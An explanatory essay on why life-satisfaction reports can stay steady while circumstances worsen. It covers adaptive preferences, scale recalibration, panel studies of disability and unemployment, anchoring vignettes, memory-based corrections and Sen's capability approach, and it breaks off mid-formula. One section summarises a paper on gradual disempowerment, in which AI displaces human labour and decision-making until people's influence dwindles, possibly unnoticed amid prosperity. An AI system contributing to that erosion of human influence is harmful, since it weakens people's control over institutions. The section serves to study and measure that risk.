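# Capability and objective indicators of welfare when satisfaction reports adapt

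## Why satisfaction can hold steady while circumstances worsen

Subjective well-being means people's own evaluations of their lives, their feelings and their sense of living well. Researchers mostly measure it by asking people. A satisfaction report is an answer to a question such as "How satisfied are you with your life, from 0 to 10?", and household surveys in Germany, Britain and Australia have asked the same people questions of this kind year after year. Some economists want the answers to become the main gauge of social progress and to decide which policies are worth their cost. *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data for Welfare Analysis* (Fabian, 2021) describes this ambition and argues against it. One old worry about using the reports this way is adaptation, in which a report drifts back towards its former level although the circumstances that moved it persist.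 This worry motivates interest in objective indicators, whose values do not depend on how people evaluate their own lives, and in capabilities, which are the things a person could do or be if they chose.

Suppose a man of sixty rates his satisfaction at 7. He keeps a garden, drives to see his brother and helps to run the village hall. Over the next fifteen years his knees fail, then his eyes, and he gives up the garden, the car and the committee. He starts listening to the radio. When an interviewer asks each year how satisfied he is, he still answers 7, or 6 in a bad year, though he can do far less than before. No one can tell from these answers whether he is worse off, or by how much.

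That man is invented, but Fabian retells a real case that took only four weeks. An interviewer asked a man in the early stages of chemotherapy whether his illness limited his hobbies. He said "quite a bit", because his hobby was gardening and it had become very difficult. Four weeks later he said "a little", explaining that he could no longer garden and was reading instead. He reported less limitation even though he had lost the ability to garden. He had presumably preferred gardening, since he could have read all along. He may also have found that he liked reading much more than he expected.

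### Adaptive preferences

Satisfaction might hold steady while circumstances worsen because people's preferences have adapted. An adaptive preference, broadly, is one that formed or changed because something restricted the person's options. The standard illustration is the fable of a hungry fox who cannot reach some grapes and declares them sour. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, used the fable against the version of utilitarianism that judges a social arrangement by how well it satisfies people's wants. A utilitarian of this kind would count no loss in keeping the fox from the grapes, because he thinks them sour anyway. Elster objects that the fox thinks them sour only because he is convinced he will never get them, so his preference can hardly justify keeping them from him.

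The philosopher Richard Holton points out in a preface to Elster's book that the fable of the fox and the grapes does not quite fit the idea of adaptive preferences. The fox in the fable has a false belief, because he calls ripe grapes sour. A fox who simply stops wanting grapes makes no mistake, and all his desires are satisfied. This second fox is the troubling one for anybody running a survey, since telling him the truth about the grapes would not change his answer. Holton draws two difficulties from him. If preferences adapt without limit, every policy will end up satisfying them, so they give no guidance about which policy to choose. The fox would also still have been better off with the grapes. None of this condemns a Stoic or a Buddhist who deliberately sets out to want only what the world offers, since the fox's desires change without his noticing.

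In *The Standard of Living*, the economist Amartya Sen (1985) imagines someone poor, exploited, overworked and ill, whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made content, and asks whether we can believe that this person is doing well. Part of his explanation for the contentment is that people who have lost often enough stop desiring what they do not expect to get, because desiring it would only bring disappointment. His argument rests on a distinction between valuing a thing and being pleased or displeased about it. Sen finds nothing puzzling in a person who says that she still values something she lacks but has learnt to be happy without it. She would report high satisfaction, but asking her what she values would reveal the loss. Sen counts happiness as one of the things that make a life go well, but not the only one.

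The adaptation argument is easy to abuse because it lets an observer overrule what people say about their own lives. *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, by Ingrid Robeyns on LibreTexts, lists three mistakes that the philosopher Serene Khader says observers make: they treat a shortage of options as a state of mind, miss a trade-off that the person made knowingly, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture or class. Robeyns accepts that adaptive preferences exist, but cites the development scholar David Clark's judgement that the evidence gives the adaptation argument only limited support. Khader defines adaptive preferences much more narrowly than Elster does. The preference must be inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, must have formed in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and must be one that we do not think she would have formed in better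 conditions.

The old man's love of the radio is adaptive in Elster's sense and probably not in Khader's, which seems right. Teschl and Comim (2005), in *Adaptive Preferences and Capabilities*, argue that critics of satisfaction data took too narrow a view of adaptation, which can be good as well as bad. Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic Adaptation*, cite psychological work on unemployment and loss that distinguishes resigned adaptation, where people passively accept their condition or lower their aspirations, from constructive adaptation, where they work to reduce the loss or take up different but equally ambitious goals. Either kind can lead someone to report a satisfaction score of 7.

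### Faded feelings, changed preferences and recalibrated scales

If the man's answer drops to 5 when he gives up the car and is back at 7 three years later, at least three different things could have happened to him.

His feelings may have faded, so that he would still take the car back but its absence no longer spoils his afternoons. If so, 7 is an accurate rating of how he feels. It is hard to prove that feelings themselves can change, and not only the words people use for them. The best evidence comes from behaviour. Frederick and Loewenstein describe an experiment in which veterans held a finger in water at 48 degrees Celsius. Those with more severe old injuries took 10.1 seconds to call the sensation painful, compared with 4.7 seconds for the others, and kept the finger in for 58 seconds, compared with 27. A different use of the word "painful" could explain the first difference but not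 the second. Frederick and Loewenstein do not call the result conclusive, because the badly injured men may have had a different idea of how much pain they should tolerate.

Or his preferences may have changed. He no longer cares about driving and now wants good company and a decent concert each week. Quality-of-life researchers divide such changes into reprioritization, where a person gives the parts of life new weights, and reconceptualization, where the person changes what counts as quality of life at all (Edelaar-Peeters and Stiggelbout, 2013, *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?*). The 7 is again sincere, and accurate judged by what he wants now. How far it should reassure anyone depends on how he came to want these things, which the score doesn't record.

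The remaining possibility is scale recalibration, where what he means by 7 changes but how he fares and feels does not. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* repeats a US National Research Council example in which a person rates a chronic pain at 7 out of 10, has a far more painful kidney stone, and then rates the chronic pain at 5, though it has not changed. Fabian calls this scale norming and gives the example of Tongans who win New Zealand visas in a lottery. Those who move typically earn much more. On a ladder from poorest to richest, these migrants placed themselves no higher than the losing applicants placed themselves, yet 0.75 rungs above where they remembered standing in Tonga.

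Memory errors could affect that result, so it helps to compare two kinds of question. Edelaar-Peeters and Stiggelbout interviewed 44 Dutch patients with spinal cord injuries three times, from early rehabilitation until some months after they had gone home. The patients rated their health by marking a line that ran from death to perfect health. They also said how many of their remaining years they would give up to have perfect health. Average health rose from 0.60 to 0.65 on the line and from 0.43 to 0.69 when measured in years of life. At the last interview, the patients also rated their health as they remembered it from the second. On the line they placed it at 0.59, although they had marked 0.67 at the time. In years of life, the remembered and original values were 0.61 and 0.62. The patients may have changed what they meant by a given point on the line, while a year remained the same length.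 With 44 patients this evidence is only suggestive, and individual answers varied more in years than on the line. In this study, as among the Tongans, recalibration seems to have hidden an improvement, and it could also hide a decline.

Only recalibration makes the report wrong about the person's own evaluation, which is what researchers wanted to measure. Where feelings have faded or preferences have changed, the report is right, but it is a mistake to treat it as a measure of circumstances. Some researchers consider recalibration part of adapting rather than an error, and the cases do overlap. *Response shifting*, a review of interview studies with patients, found that in ten of 14 studies, researchers reported what they took to be recalibration. The signs included patients lowering their expectations to avoid disappointment, which may well change how they feel, too. Fabian puts that combination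 in a separate category and concludes that researchers cannot distinguish the processes using satisfaction scores alone.

### A model of slow decline

Fading feelings are the easiest to put into arithmetic. Let W stand for a person's circumstances, and R for their reference point, the level they treat as normal and judge the present against. The satisfaction report depends on the gap between the two:

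report = c + (W − R)

The constant c is the answer the person gives when life is just as usual. (Frederick and Loewenstein suggest such a term because an average pizza is still pleasant.) Each year the reference point moves a fraction λ of the way towards where circumstances stood the year before:

Rₜ = Rₜ₋₁ + λ(Wₜ₋₁ − Rₜ₋₁)

The rule for R is common in the literature on adaptation. Frederick and Loewenstein apply it to a week in which λ is 0.5 and some good thing, such as hours of sunshine, varies from day to day. Five units feel like +2 on Tuesday, after a run of threes, but like −1 on Friday, after a twelve and a four.

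If W falls by d every year, each fall widens the gap between W and R by d, while adaptation closes a fraction λ of the previous year's gap. The gap stops growing when these two amounts are equal, which happens when it reaches d/λ. This limit depends on how fast W falls, but not on how far it has fallen in total.

On a scale of 0 to 100, W and R both start at 80, c is 70 and λ is 0.5. One person loses one point a year for 20 years, while another loses all 20 points in the first year.

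| Year | W, slow fall | Report, slow fall | W, sudden fall | Report, sudden fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| 1 | 79 | 69 | 60 | 50 |
| 2 | 78 | 68.5 | 60 | 60 |
| 5 | 75 | 68.1 | 60 | 68.8 |
| 10 | 70 | 68.0 | 60 | 70.0 |
| 20 | 60 | 68.0 | 60 | 70.0 |

The slow loser's reported satisfaction is down 2 points after a loss of 10 and still down 2 points after a loss of 20. The sudden loser's drops sharply at once and then recovers. Both people accumulate 40 point-years of dissatisfaction, but the slow loser's never exceeds 2 points in any one survey, which ordinary noise could hide. When the slow decline stops, reported satisfaction returns to 70, so a researcher with only these reports would record an improvement.

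This example is only illustrative. Nobody has measured λ at 0.5 for life in general, and the result is sensitive to its value. If λ is 0.1, the shortfall approaches 10 points instead of 2. It reaches nearly 9 after twenty years, which a decent survey would detect. If people adjust to this year's circumstances instead of last year's, the shortfall is smaller, d(1 − λ)/λ, or 1 point in the example with λ at 0.5.

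The value of λ also varies between losses. People hardly seem to adapt to noise. Frederick and Loewenstein cite a study in which residents near a new highway were as irritated after sixteen months as after four. The complete recovery in the last column is also too optimistic. *Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being* reports that panel studies, which follow the same people over time, link unemployment and disability to lasting changes in well-being. Some reference points also stay fixed. Russian émigrés who lost their fortunes in 1917 appear from their memoirs to have felt poor for the rest of their lives, because they kept comparing themselves with what they had once owned. Their grandchildren would not have had that reference point, which matters for any decline that takes longer than a generation.

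### Self-reported and subjective

Researchers can still ask people about their circumstances, because who supplies an answer is separate from what the answer is about. A woman who tells an interviewer that her household takes in 2,500 euros a month is reporting her income, not evaluating it. She may misremember or lie, but getting used to her income gives her no reason to state a different figure. Conversely, if her husband guesses how satisfied she is, his answer is still about her satisfaction.

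The German household panel records both people's incomes and their satisfaction with them, and Wunder (2009), in *Adaptation to Income Over Time*, used it to compare the two. For a household on 2,500 euros a month, the estimates imply that rising standards fully offset the effect on satisfaction of real income growth of up to 2 per cent a year. Incomes in the sample grew at about that rate or slightly slower. So people's satisfaction with their income can stay the same while the income they report slowly changes. Wunder also found that people adapt less strongly to losses than to gains, so satisfaction may not hold as steady when income slowly falls as when it slowly rises.

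A question that seems factual can still require people to judge what is normal, enough or good. The less it does so, the less a shift in their standards can affect the answer. When asked "Were you limited in pursuing your hobbies?", the chemotherapy patient answered by a standard that had changed. "How many hours did you spend in the garden last week?" would have left much less room for that. The Tongan ladder question is about wealth, but each migrant had to decide who counts as rich.

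### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI could cause a slow decline across whole societies, which would be a hard test for any measure of welfare. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems have always needed human labour, thought and cooperation. As AI takes over work, decisions, art and even companionship, that need shrinks, and human influence shrinks with it. This could happen without any AI system seizing power, because firms and governments that keep humans involved lose ground to those that do not, and losing influence in one system makes it harder to defend in the others. At the extreme, which the paper calls absolute disempowerment, people could no longer secure basic necessities. In the milder version,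 relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer while their share of influence dwindles, and the prosperity may mask the loss. The paper argues from where incentives lead, not from something that has already happened, and it calls for ways to measure human influence so that people could tell if it were declining. Satisfaction reports would measure this badly, partly because of adaptation, but also because parts of W move in opposite directions in the milder version. Income and comfort rise while influence falls, and a person asked for one number has to combine them, so the average answer could rise throughout.

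## How far reports adapt and whether they can be corrected

### Disability

Household surveys that interview the same people every year let researchers compare answers from before and after someone becomes disabled. Stockel (2023), in *Adaptation in life satisfaction and self-assessed health to disability*, did this for 9,543 people in the UK's Understanding Society survey who developed a long-standing illness or disability. Their life satisfaction and ratings of their own health both fell substantially at onset. Both then partly recovered, but life satisfaction recovered more, and the difference persisted. Someone who looked only at their life satisfaction would conclude that disability did less lasting harm than their health ratings suggest.

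De Hond, Bakx and Versteegh found a starker contrast among older Europeans in *Can time heal all wounds?* (2019). They followed about 5,000 people, aged 72 on average, who developed lasting trouble with everyday tasks such as shopping, cooking or managing money. The table below applies the estimates in de Hond and colleagues' 2018 working paper to a person with 2.4 of these limitations, the average number. Each figure shows how far the person is below their level before the limitations began. The figures are in the statistical model's units, which differ between the two columns, so they can be compared only within a column.

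| Time since the limitations began | Life satisfaction | Self-rated health |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 years | −0.45 | −1.62 |
| 2.1 to 5.5 years | −0.32 | −1.66 |
| More than 5.5 years | 0.00 | −1.63 |

Satisfaction recovers fully, while health ratings stay down. The last row is the least precise. In the published version, de Hond and colleagues concluded that people's health ratings adapt, but too slowly to offset their worsening health.

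Other researchers have found less recovery in the same surveys. In *Temporary Setback or Lasting Challenge?*, Kohler and Vanhoutte (2025) studied more than 3,500 people in the European survey who had developed difficulty with at least one basic activity of daily living. People whose difficulty soon passed returned to their old level of well-being, but this is hardly adaptation, since their circumstances had recovered too. People whose difficulty lasted adapted much less. At onset, before anyone had had time to adapt, life satisfaction changed least of the three measures. It fell by 0.11 standard deviations, while scores on a quality-of-life questionnaire fell by 0.23 and scores on a depression scale worsened by 0.27. In the British survey that Stockel used, Ta found partial adaptation after three or more years among those who became disabled youngest, and describes them as the exception.

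### Opposite findings from the same surveys

In the best-known disagreement, which dates from 2007, the psychologist Richard Lucas reported almost no adaptation to disability in a German and a British national panel. Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, used the same panels and estimated that people regained 30 to 50 per cent of the satisfaction they had lost.

Oswald and Powdthavee counted people as disabled if they were too sick or disabled to work, and as severely disabled if they also could not do a basic task such as climbing stairs or dressing. In the British panel, which measures satisfaction from 1 to 7, they could trace 61 people through at least five consecutive years. Their satisfaction averaged about 4.8 before onset, 3.7 in the year of onset and 4.1 two years later.

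For the full sample they fitted an equation with three parts: the effect of being disabled now, the effect of having been disabled in the previous three years, and an extra term for people to whom both apply. Adding the three gives the effect on somebody disabled throughout. They estimated the equation in two ways. A fixed-effects model compares each person only with the same person in other years. A random-effects model also draws on comparisons between different people, and assumes that the lasting differences between them have nothing to do with who becomes disabled. For severe disability the two models gave these results:

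| | Random effects | Fixed effects |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled now | −0.96 | −0.60 |
| Disabled in all three previous years | −0.66 | −0.06 |
| Extra term when both apply | +0.56 | +0.25 |
| Total after three years | −1.06 | −0.41 |

With random effects, the loss starts at 0.96 and grows slightly. With fixed effects, it starts at 0.60 and shrinks by about a third. Most of the difference comes from the second row, and an invented example shows why. Suppose everyone loses two points on becoming disabled and regains one within three years. Half are cheerful people who start at 7, and half are gloomy people who start at 5. In their first year of disability they report 5 and 3, an average of 4. If all the cheerful people get well within three years, only gloomy people are still disabled, and they now report 4. The newly disabled and the long-term disabled therefore have the same average, so comparing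 different people shows no adaptation, even though everyone regained half of what they lost.

The assumption behind random effects looks false here, because people who became disabled were already less satisfied beforehand (4.8) than people who were never disabled (roughly 5.3). Lucas used multilevel models, which Oswald and Powdthavee regard as closer to random effects. They think this explains the disagreement but say they cannot be certain. The fixed-effects estimates are more trustworthy for judging whether people change after onset, but they are not very stable. When Oswald and Powdthavee kept only the people who stayed in the survey throughout, estimated adaptation to severe disability rose from about a third to more than 60 per cent. The evidence therefore supports partial adaptation, but not any particular percentage.

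How far people adapt also varies a good deal around the average. *Personality prior to disability determines adaptation* (2011) reports on 307 people who became disabled. After four years, moderately agreeable people were 0.32 standard deviations more satisfied than moderately disagreeable ones. Some apparent adaptation may also be competence. Someone who has learnt to handle a wheelchair well can get to more places than in the first month, so their reported satisfaction may rise because their life has improved. VoxEU's *Adaptation to life events* raises the question of whether such a person has adapted to disability or learnt a new skill.

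### Unemployment

People adapt much less to unemployment. *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2007) followed West Germans from 1984 to 2003 and observed about 2,100 entries into unemployment. It estimated separate effects for the first year out of work, the second year and so on, comparing people with themselves in other years. The effects were mostly indistinguishable from one another, though somewhat smaller after five years. With the same method, the paper found complete adaptation to marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child and being laid off. Being laid off lowered satisfaction for about a year, but the effect of being unemployed persisted. Lucas was one of the paper's four authors, so his doubts about adaptation to disability did not come from doubting adaptation in general.

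Recent reviewers have not overturned this view. *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?* (2024) summarises the literature by quoting Diener and colleagues' judgement that people adapt completely to marriage but do not fully adapt to unemployment or severe disability, even after many years.

### Anchoring vignettes

None of these studies separates a change in how people feel from a change in how they use the rating scale, known as scale recalibration. Anchoring vignettes are meant to measure this recalibration. The interviewer describes a few invented people, asks the respondent to rate those people's lives on the same scale, and uses the ratings to interpret the respondent's answer about their own life.

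Suppose a woman rates her own life at 7. She gives 4 to Anna, whose back pain keeps her at home most days, and 8 to Ben, who is healthy and sees his friends every week. Five years later she rates herself at 7 again and Ben at 8, but now gives Anna 6. Her first answer lay three quarters of the way from Anna to Ben, and her second lies halfway. Halfway between Anna and Ben on her original scale is 6, so her steady 7 concealed a fall of one point. (In the simplest version of the method, researchers record only whether people place themselves below, between or above the vignettes. She was between Anna and Ben both times, so that version would miss the fall.)

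The correction depends on two assumptions. Response consistency means that people rate themselves and the invented characters in the vignettes by the same standard. Vignette equivalence means that everyone who reads a description pictures the same level of well-being. Gary King and colleagues set out both in 2004, when they introduced the method to compare countries, and later tests have given mixed results. Arthur van Soest and colleagues asked Irish students to rate their own drinking and that of people in vignettes, and to say how much they drank. Correcting with the vignettes brought the students' ratings closer to the amounts they reported, which supports response consistency. In *Slipping Anchor?* (2011), Teresa Bago d'Uva and colleagues tested both assumptions among older English people. If everyone pictures the same two characters, the perceived difference between them should not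 depend on who is judging, but it did for both physical and mental functioning. Their main test also rejected response consistency, although a weaker version did not reject it for mental functioning.

Vignette equivalence is especially doubtful when people adapt. The woman may have raised Anna's rating because "6" now means something different to her. Or she may have spent a year at home with a bad back and learnt that it is more bearable than she had thought. In the second case her view of Anna's life has changed but her scale has not, so the correction would show a decline that had not happened.

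### Corrections based on memory

A second way to correct reports uses people's memories instead of invented characters. Researchers ask people how satisfied they are now and how satisfied they were some years ago. People give both answers in the same interview, so they presumably use the same scale for both. Researchers can then compare the remembered score with the one the person gave at the time.

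Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, turned this into a correction for national averages. Suppose a country averages 7 in two surveys five years apart, but people in the second survey say they stood at 8 five years ago. The correction first allows for faulty memory. Prati and Senik interviewed 1,647 Americans twice, two weeks apart, which is too short a time for the scale to change much, and found that people remembered their earlier score as 0.12 points lower than it had been. Adding this back turns the 8 into 8.12, so the country has fallen by 1.12 points on today's scale. Converting the present level into the old units then requires a guess about how the scale has changed. If the whole scale slid down, the present level is 7 − 1.12 = 5.88. If the bottom stayed fixed and the scale shrank, it is 7 × 7/8.12 = 6.03. Both guesses give a fall of about one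 point, although the reported average did not change.

Something like this seems to have happened in Ukraine, where average satisfaction was the same in 2023 as in 2018 despite the Russian invasion. When Prati and Senik applied the correction, they found a significant fall. They found another in 2020, when reported satisfaction held steady in much of the world during the pandemic. These results are the most relevant to concerns about hidden decline, because recalibration had hidden improvements in the earlier cases of migrants and rehabilitation patients.

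The correction has larger effects over a long period. Between 1959 and 2008, Americans kept placing themselves about 0.7 points above where they remembered standing five years earlier, yet their current scores showed no clear trend. Prati and Senik add up the gains across the five-year periods. Depending on what they assume about the scale, American satisfaction either doubled or multiplied by about two and a half, reaching 17.2 on the ten-rung ladder of 1959.

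Richard Easterlin, the economist who drew attention to the flat trend, explained the same answers differently. On his account, people recall how they lived rather than how they felt, and judge that life by today's standards. The past therefore looks worse than it seemed at the time, even though satisfaction has stayed flat. Prati and Senik accept that the two explanations fit the data equally well. They do not estimate how much each contributes, and they present their series as what follows if recalibration is the explanation, so 17.2 should not be read as a measurement of how Americans felt. The same objection applies in principle to the Ukrainian result, since people could be judging their remembered peacetime lives by wartime standards, but most people would readily believe that the war made Ukrainians less satisfied.

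Recalibration probably does not fully explain how satisfaction changes after major life events. According to Prati and Senik, Odermatt and Stutzer reached this conclusion by comparing remembered with original scores in German data from the 1980s. But recalibration may affect even the most robust findings. In *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports*, Kaiser (2021) found that unemployment and widowhood had particularly strong effects on how British respondents used the scale.

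The simplest correction is to ask people whether they are more or less satisfied than a year ago. Kaiser and Prati (2025), in *Why you should measure subjective changes*, compared this question with the usual method of subtracting last year's score from this year's. Among British respondents whose score had not changed, 37 per cent said that they felt better or worse. Events such as job loss, childbirth and divorce explained between four and twelve times as much of the variation in the direct answers as in the subtracted scores. The direct question is therefore much more sensitive to such events, but Easterlin's objection applies again. A man who has just been promoted may say he is more satisfied because he remembers the promotion, without consulting his feelings.

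### The case for satisfaction data

Defenders of satisfaction data can grant almost all of this. Partial adaptation means that the reports still register a lasting loss. Some of the recovery also looks like a real recovery of feeling. Oswald and Powdthavee cite a study by Riis and colleagues, who sampled the moods of kidney patients on dialysis as they went about their days and found little sign that they were less happy than healthy people. A change in what "7" means over a whole life would not easily produce that. (Oswald and Powdthavee also found a rebound on a questionnaire about mental distress, the GHQ, but this is weaker support than it seems. The GHQ asks people to compare themselves with how they usually are, so a new normal can change the answers.)

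The reports also predict outcomes that do not depend on how anyone uses a scale, which they would not do if the answers were arbitrary. Zaninotto and Steptoe (2019), in *Association Between Subjective Well-being and Living Longer Without Disability or Illness*, followed 9,761 older English people for up to ten years. Those who reported better feelings lived longer and spent more of the extra years free of disability and chronic disease. The OECD's updated *Guidelines on Measuring Subjective Well-being* (2025) cites studies that link people's reports to their later mental and physical health, how they fare at work, and how they vote. Earlier research had also found that dissatisfied workers are more likely to quit.

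The most important argument for satisfaction reports is that a person answering a general question can take anything into account, including troubles that no one thought to put on a list of indicators. The OECD mentions relationships, leisure and community life, and points out that discontent can grow while economic figures look good. Unemployment is the best example. Clark and colleagues found that it lowered satisfaction year after year, even when they held household income constant. A government that tracked only incomes would think it had solved the problem once benefits replaced the lost wages.

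These arguments justify collecting satisfaction reports, but they do not show that a 7 today means what it did thirty years ago. Prediction mostly tests whether the scale ranks people correctly at one time, and a slow, shared change in the scale could leave that ranking intact. Similarly, someone's pay in pounds is a good guide to what they can afford compared with their neighbours this year, even though a pound buys far less than it did in 1990.

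The OECD's recommendations fit this reading. Close to 90 per cent of its member countries already collect life satisfaction in national household surveys. The OECD now proposes a short core module of three questions: one about satisfaction with life, one about whether people find what they do worthwhile, and a new one about pain. It recommends that statistical offices ask them at least once a year, of at least 2,000 people and ideally 5,000, near the start of the interview so that questions about money or politics do not influence the answers. The OECD treats the results as a complement to objective measures because the two can diverge in informative ways. For the same reason, it advises asking about income, health, skills, safety and social connections in the same survey. De Hond and colleagues argue on practical grounds for using both kinds of measure, because satisfaction alone can make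 a group seem to be doing well when illness has taken away many of its opportunities, and health data alone would miss what happens in the rest of people's lives.

### Slow and shared decline

Almost all the panel evidence concerns events with a date. Researchers line people up by the year they became disabled or lost a job, then look at the years before and after. A slow decline has no such year, and the records contain only indirect hints about it. Men in the German panel became less satisfied up to four years before they entered unemployment. British respondents who became disabled were already less satisfied than average beforehand, in some cases probably because their health had been failing for years. So reports can respond to trouble that builds gradually, and a "return to baseline" may be a return to a level that had already dropped.

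There is little direct evidence on gradual illness. In *Longitudinal Changes in Subjective Well-Being and Loneliness in Parkinson's Disease* (2026), patients reported the same life satisfaction and loneliness after a year, while their sense that they could pursue their goals declined. This is what we would expect if satisfaction reports do not reflect a loss of agency, but the disease may not have progressed much in a year.

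The larger difficulty is that these designs cannot detect a decline that affects everyone. Clark and colleagues, and de Hond and colleagues, include a separate term for each survey year so that a recession or an epidemic does not distort their estimates. These terms absorb any change that affects all respondents equally in a given year. If AI gradually reduced the influence of a whole population, the year terms would absorb any resulting change in satisfaction, and the estimated effects of disability or unemployment could look just as they do now. There would also be no unaffected group for comparison. The findings on unemployment do suggest that satisfaction would stay low among people who lost their work and wanted it back, but they provide little evidence about people who keep a comfortable life and lose their say in how things are run.

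Memory-based corrections can detect a shared decline, as they did in Ukraine, but a slow decline is harder to detect. Someone who loses a little each year may truthfully answer "about the same as last year" twenty times in a row. Asking about five years ago makes the change larger but the memory less reliable, and small errors accumulate when successive comparisons are added together. Prati and Senik's estimate of 0.12 for the memory bias comes from Americans, while the bias is about 0.44 in South African data they cite. Using the American figure in South Africa would make each five-year step look 0.32 points too favourable. Over twenty years the error would reach 1.3 points, enough to hide a serious decline.

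These methods also need answers from the early years, which nobody can collect afterwards. The polling company Gallup dropped its question about life five years earlier from its world survey in 2009 and did not bring it back until 2023.

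## Capabilities as an alternative to satisfaction

Even a perfectly corrected satisfaction report would record only how people evaluate their lives. In lectures at Stanford in 1979, Sen proposed looking instead at what people are able to do and be. *Functionings and Capabilities* (Basu and López-Calva, 2002) traces this idea back as far as Aristotle. The old man who gave up his garden, his car and his committee may sincerely answer 7 every year, even as a list of the things he can still do would get shorter.

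### Functionings, capability and conversion factors

A functioning is something a person is or does, such as being well nourished, having friends or helping to run a village hall. A person's capability is the set of combinations of functionings they could achieve, whether or not they choose them. Combinations matter because functionings that are possible separately may not be possible together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a poor single parent in a country with little public support. She could take a job that pays for her children's food or stay at home and look after them properly, but she cannot do both. Her capability set therefore doesn't include a life in which her children are both fed and looked after.

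In this approach, goods and money matter only as means. Conversion factors determine how much functioning a person gets from a good. They may be personal (physical condition, skill), social (laws, customs) or environmental (roads, climate). Sen imagines two poor people, one of whom earns and eats more than the other but is worse nourished because of a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. Comparing their incomes, or even their meals, would rank them in the wrong order.

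Sen also put the idea into notation. Let x stand for the goods a person has and c(x) for the characteristics that make those goods useful. Let f stand for one way in which the person can use them. The functionings that result are

b = f(c(x))

Usually several ways of using the goods are open to the person. Call the set of them F. Trying every f in F gives everything the person could achieve with the goods x:

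P(x) = { f(c(x)), for every f in F }

The person may also be able to get hold of other goods. If X is the set of all the bundles of goods within reach, the person's capability is everything they could achieve with any of those bundles:

Q(X) = { f(c(x)), for every f in F and every x in X }

Basu and López-Calva's standard illustration is a bicycle with two possible owners, one of them disabled. In this version, Ann and Ben own identical bicycles, and Ben has a bad hip. The bicycles have the same characteristics: each rolls along a road when someone pedals or pushes it, and has a basket that holds 10 kilograms. The table gives invented figures for how far each person can get from home in half an hour and how much shopping each can bring back.

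| Way of using the bicycle | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ride with the basket empty | 8 km, 0 kg | cannot |
| Ride with the basket full | 6 km, 10 kg | cannot |
| Push it with the basket full | 2 km, 10 kg | 1 km, 10 kg |
| Leave it at home and walk | 2 km, 4 kg | 1 km, 0 kg |

Ann and Ben have the same goods, x, with the same characteristics, c(x), but F, the set of ways to use them, has four members for Ann and two for Ben, and Ben gets less out of pushing than Ann does. P(x), the set of functionings each can achieve with x, therefore contains the four pairs in Ann's column for her and the two in Ben's column for him. If Ben could afford an electric tricycle, it would belong to X, the set of goods available to him, and his capability would grow even if his hip did not improve. If custom forbade women to cycle, Ann would lose the pairs in the first two rows even though she still owned the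 bicycle.

The old man's capability can also shrink while his car stays in perfect order. If his eyes fail, x has not changed, but F no longer includes driving the car. The formulas do not include his satisfaction. Basu and López-Calva treat satisfaction as a further step, since goods make functionings possible and functionings may then make people happy. They describe a formal model by the economist Carmen Herrero in which a person's capability can grow while their utility falls.

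### Fasting and starving

Sen's best-known reason for recording what people could do and be, as well as what they actually do and are, is a comparison between two people who are equally undernourished. One is starving because she is very poor. The other is fasting for religious reasons and could eat if he wished. A record of functionings alone would be simpler, but it would show no difference between them. The faster's capability set includes both being well nourished and being undernourished, while the starving woman's includes only being undernourished. Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, gives the historical example of Gandhi, who was no better nourished than a famine victim when he fasted in protest against British rule in India.

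Sen suggests two ways to account for the options a person had but did not choose. One is to give those options some value, as well as the life the person chose. The other is to describe the functioning more fully, so that "going without food when one could eat" is a different functioning from "going without food".

Options matter even to someone who would never have taken them, though perhaps not much. Suppose a woman can choose among four ways of life, A, B, C and D, and chooses A. Then B, C and D disappear. She lives exactly as before and would say so in a survey. Sen thinks it reasonable to hold that she has lost something, but he also thinks the life people actually lead should count for most in judging their standard of living. He says the quality of the options matters as well as their number. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a choice between two equally good brands of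 washing liquid, which adds almost nothing to anyone's freedom.

### The argument from adaptation

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach* names adaptive preferences as one of the concerns from which Sen began. That concern leads to an argument for measuring capability:

1. A measure of welfare should register a serious loss even when the person has got used to it.
2. Satisfaction reports do not do this reliably.
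3. Facts about people and their surroundings determine what they can be and do, whether or not they mind.
4. A measure of capability will therefore register the loss.

The claim that satisfaction reports are unreliable is the easiest of the argument's steps to defend. People often adapt only partly, or hardly at all, so the reports miss less than Sen's examples suggest, but the argument requires only that they be unreliable. A researcher who sees no change in reported satisfaction needs other evidence to find out whether anything was lost.

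### Informed contentment

The philosopher L. W. Sumner holds that a person's welfare consists in being satisfied with their life, provided that the satisfaction is authentic. Satisfaction is authentic when the person is properly informed about their situation and judges it by their own standards, not ones produced by manipulation or oppression. Someone who agrees with Sumner will say that the first premise begs the question. If the old man knows exactly what he has given up and has accepted it, losing several abilities may not have reduced his welfare.

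Sumner's view supports satisfaction surveys less than it may seem to, because nobody can tell from a satisfaction score of 7 whether the respondent knew what else was possible or where their standards came from. Sumner and Sen can agree that when propaganda has made an exploited worker content, the contentment does not show that the worker is doing well, but they disagree about the contentment of a well-informed Stoic.

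Fleurbaey, Schokkaert and Decancq (2008), in *What good is happiness?*, reply on the subjectivist's own ground. They accept that people should be the judges of their own lives and conclude that this is a reason *not* to use satisfaction levels. In their model, how satisfied someone is depends on three things: the functionings they have (b), the way they rank different possible lives (R), and the frame of reference they judge by (A), which includes their aspirations, their past and the people they compare themselves with:

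satisfaction = σ(b, R, A)

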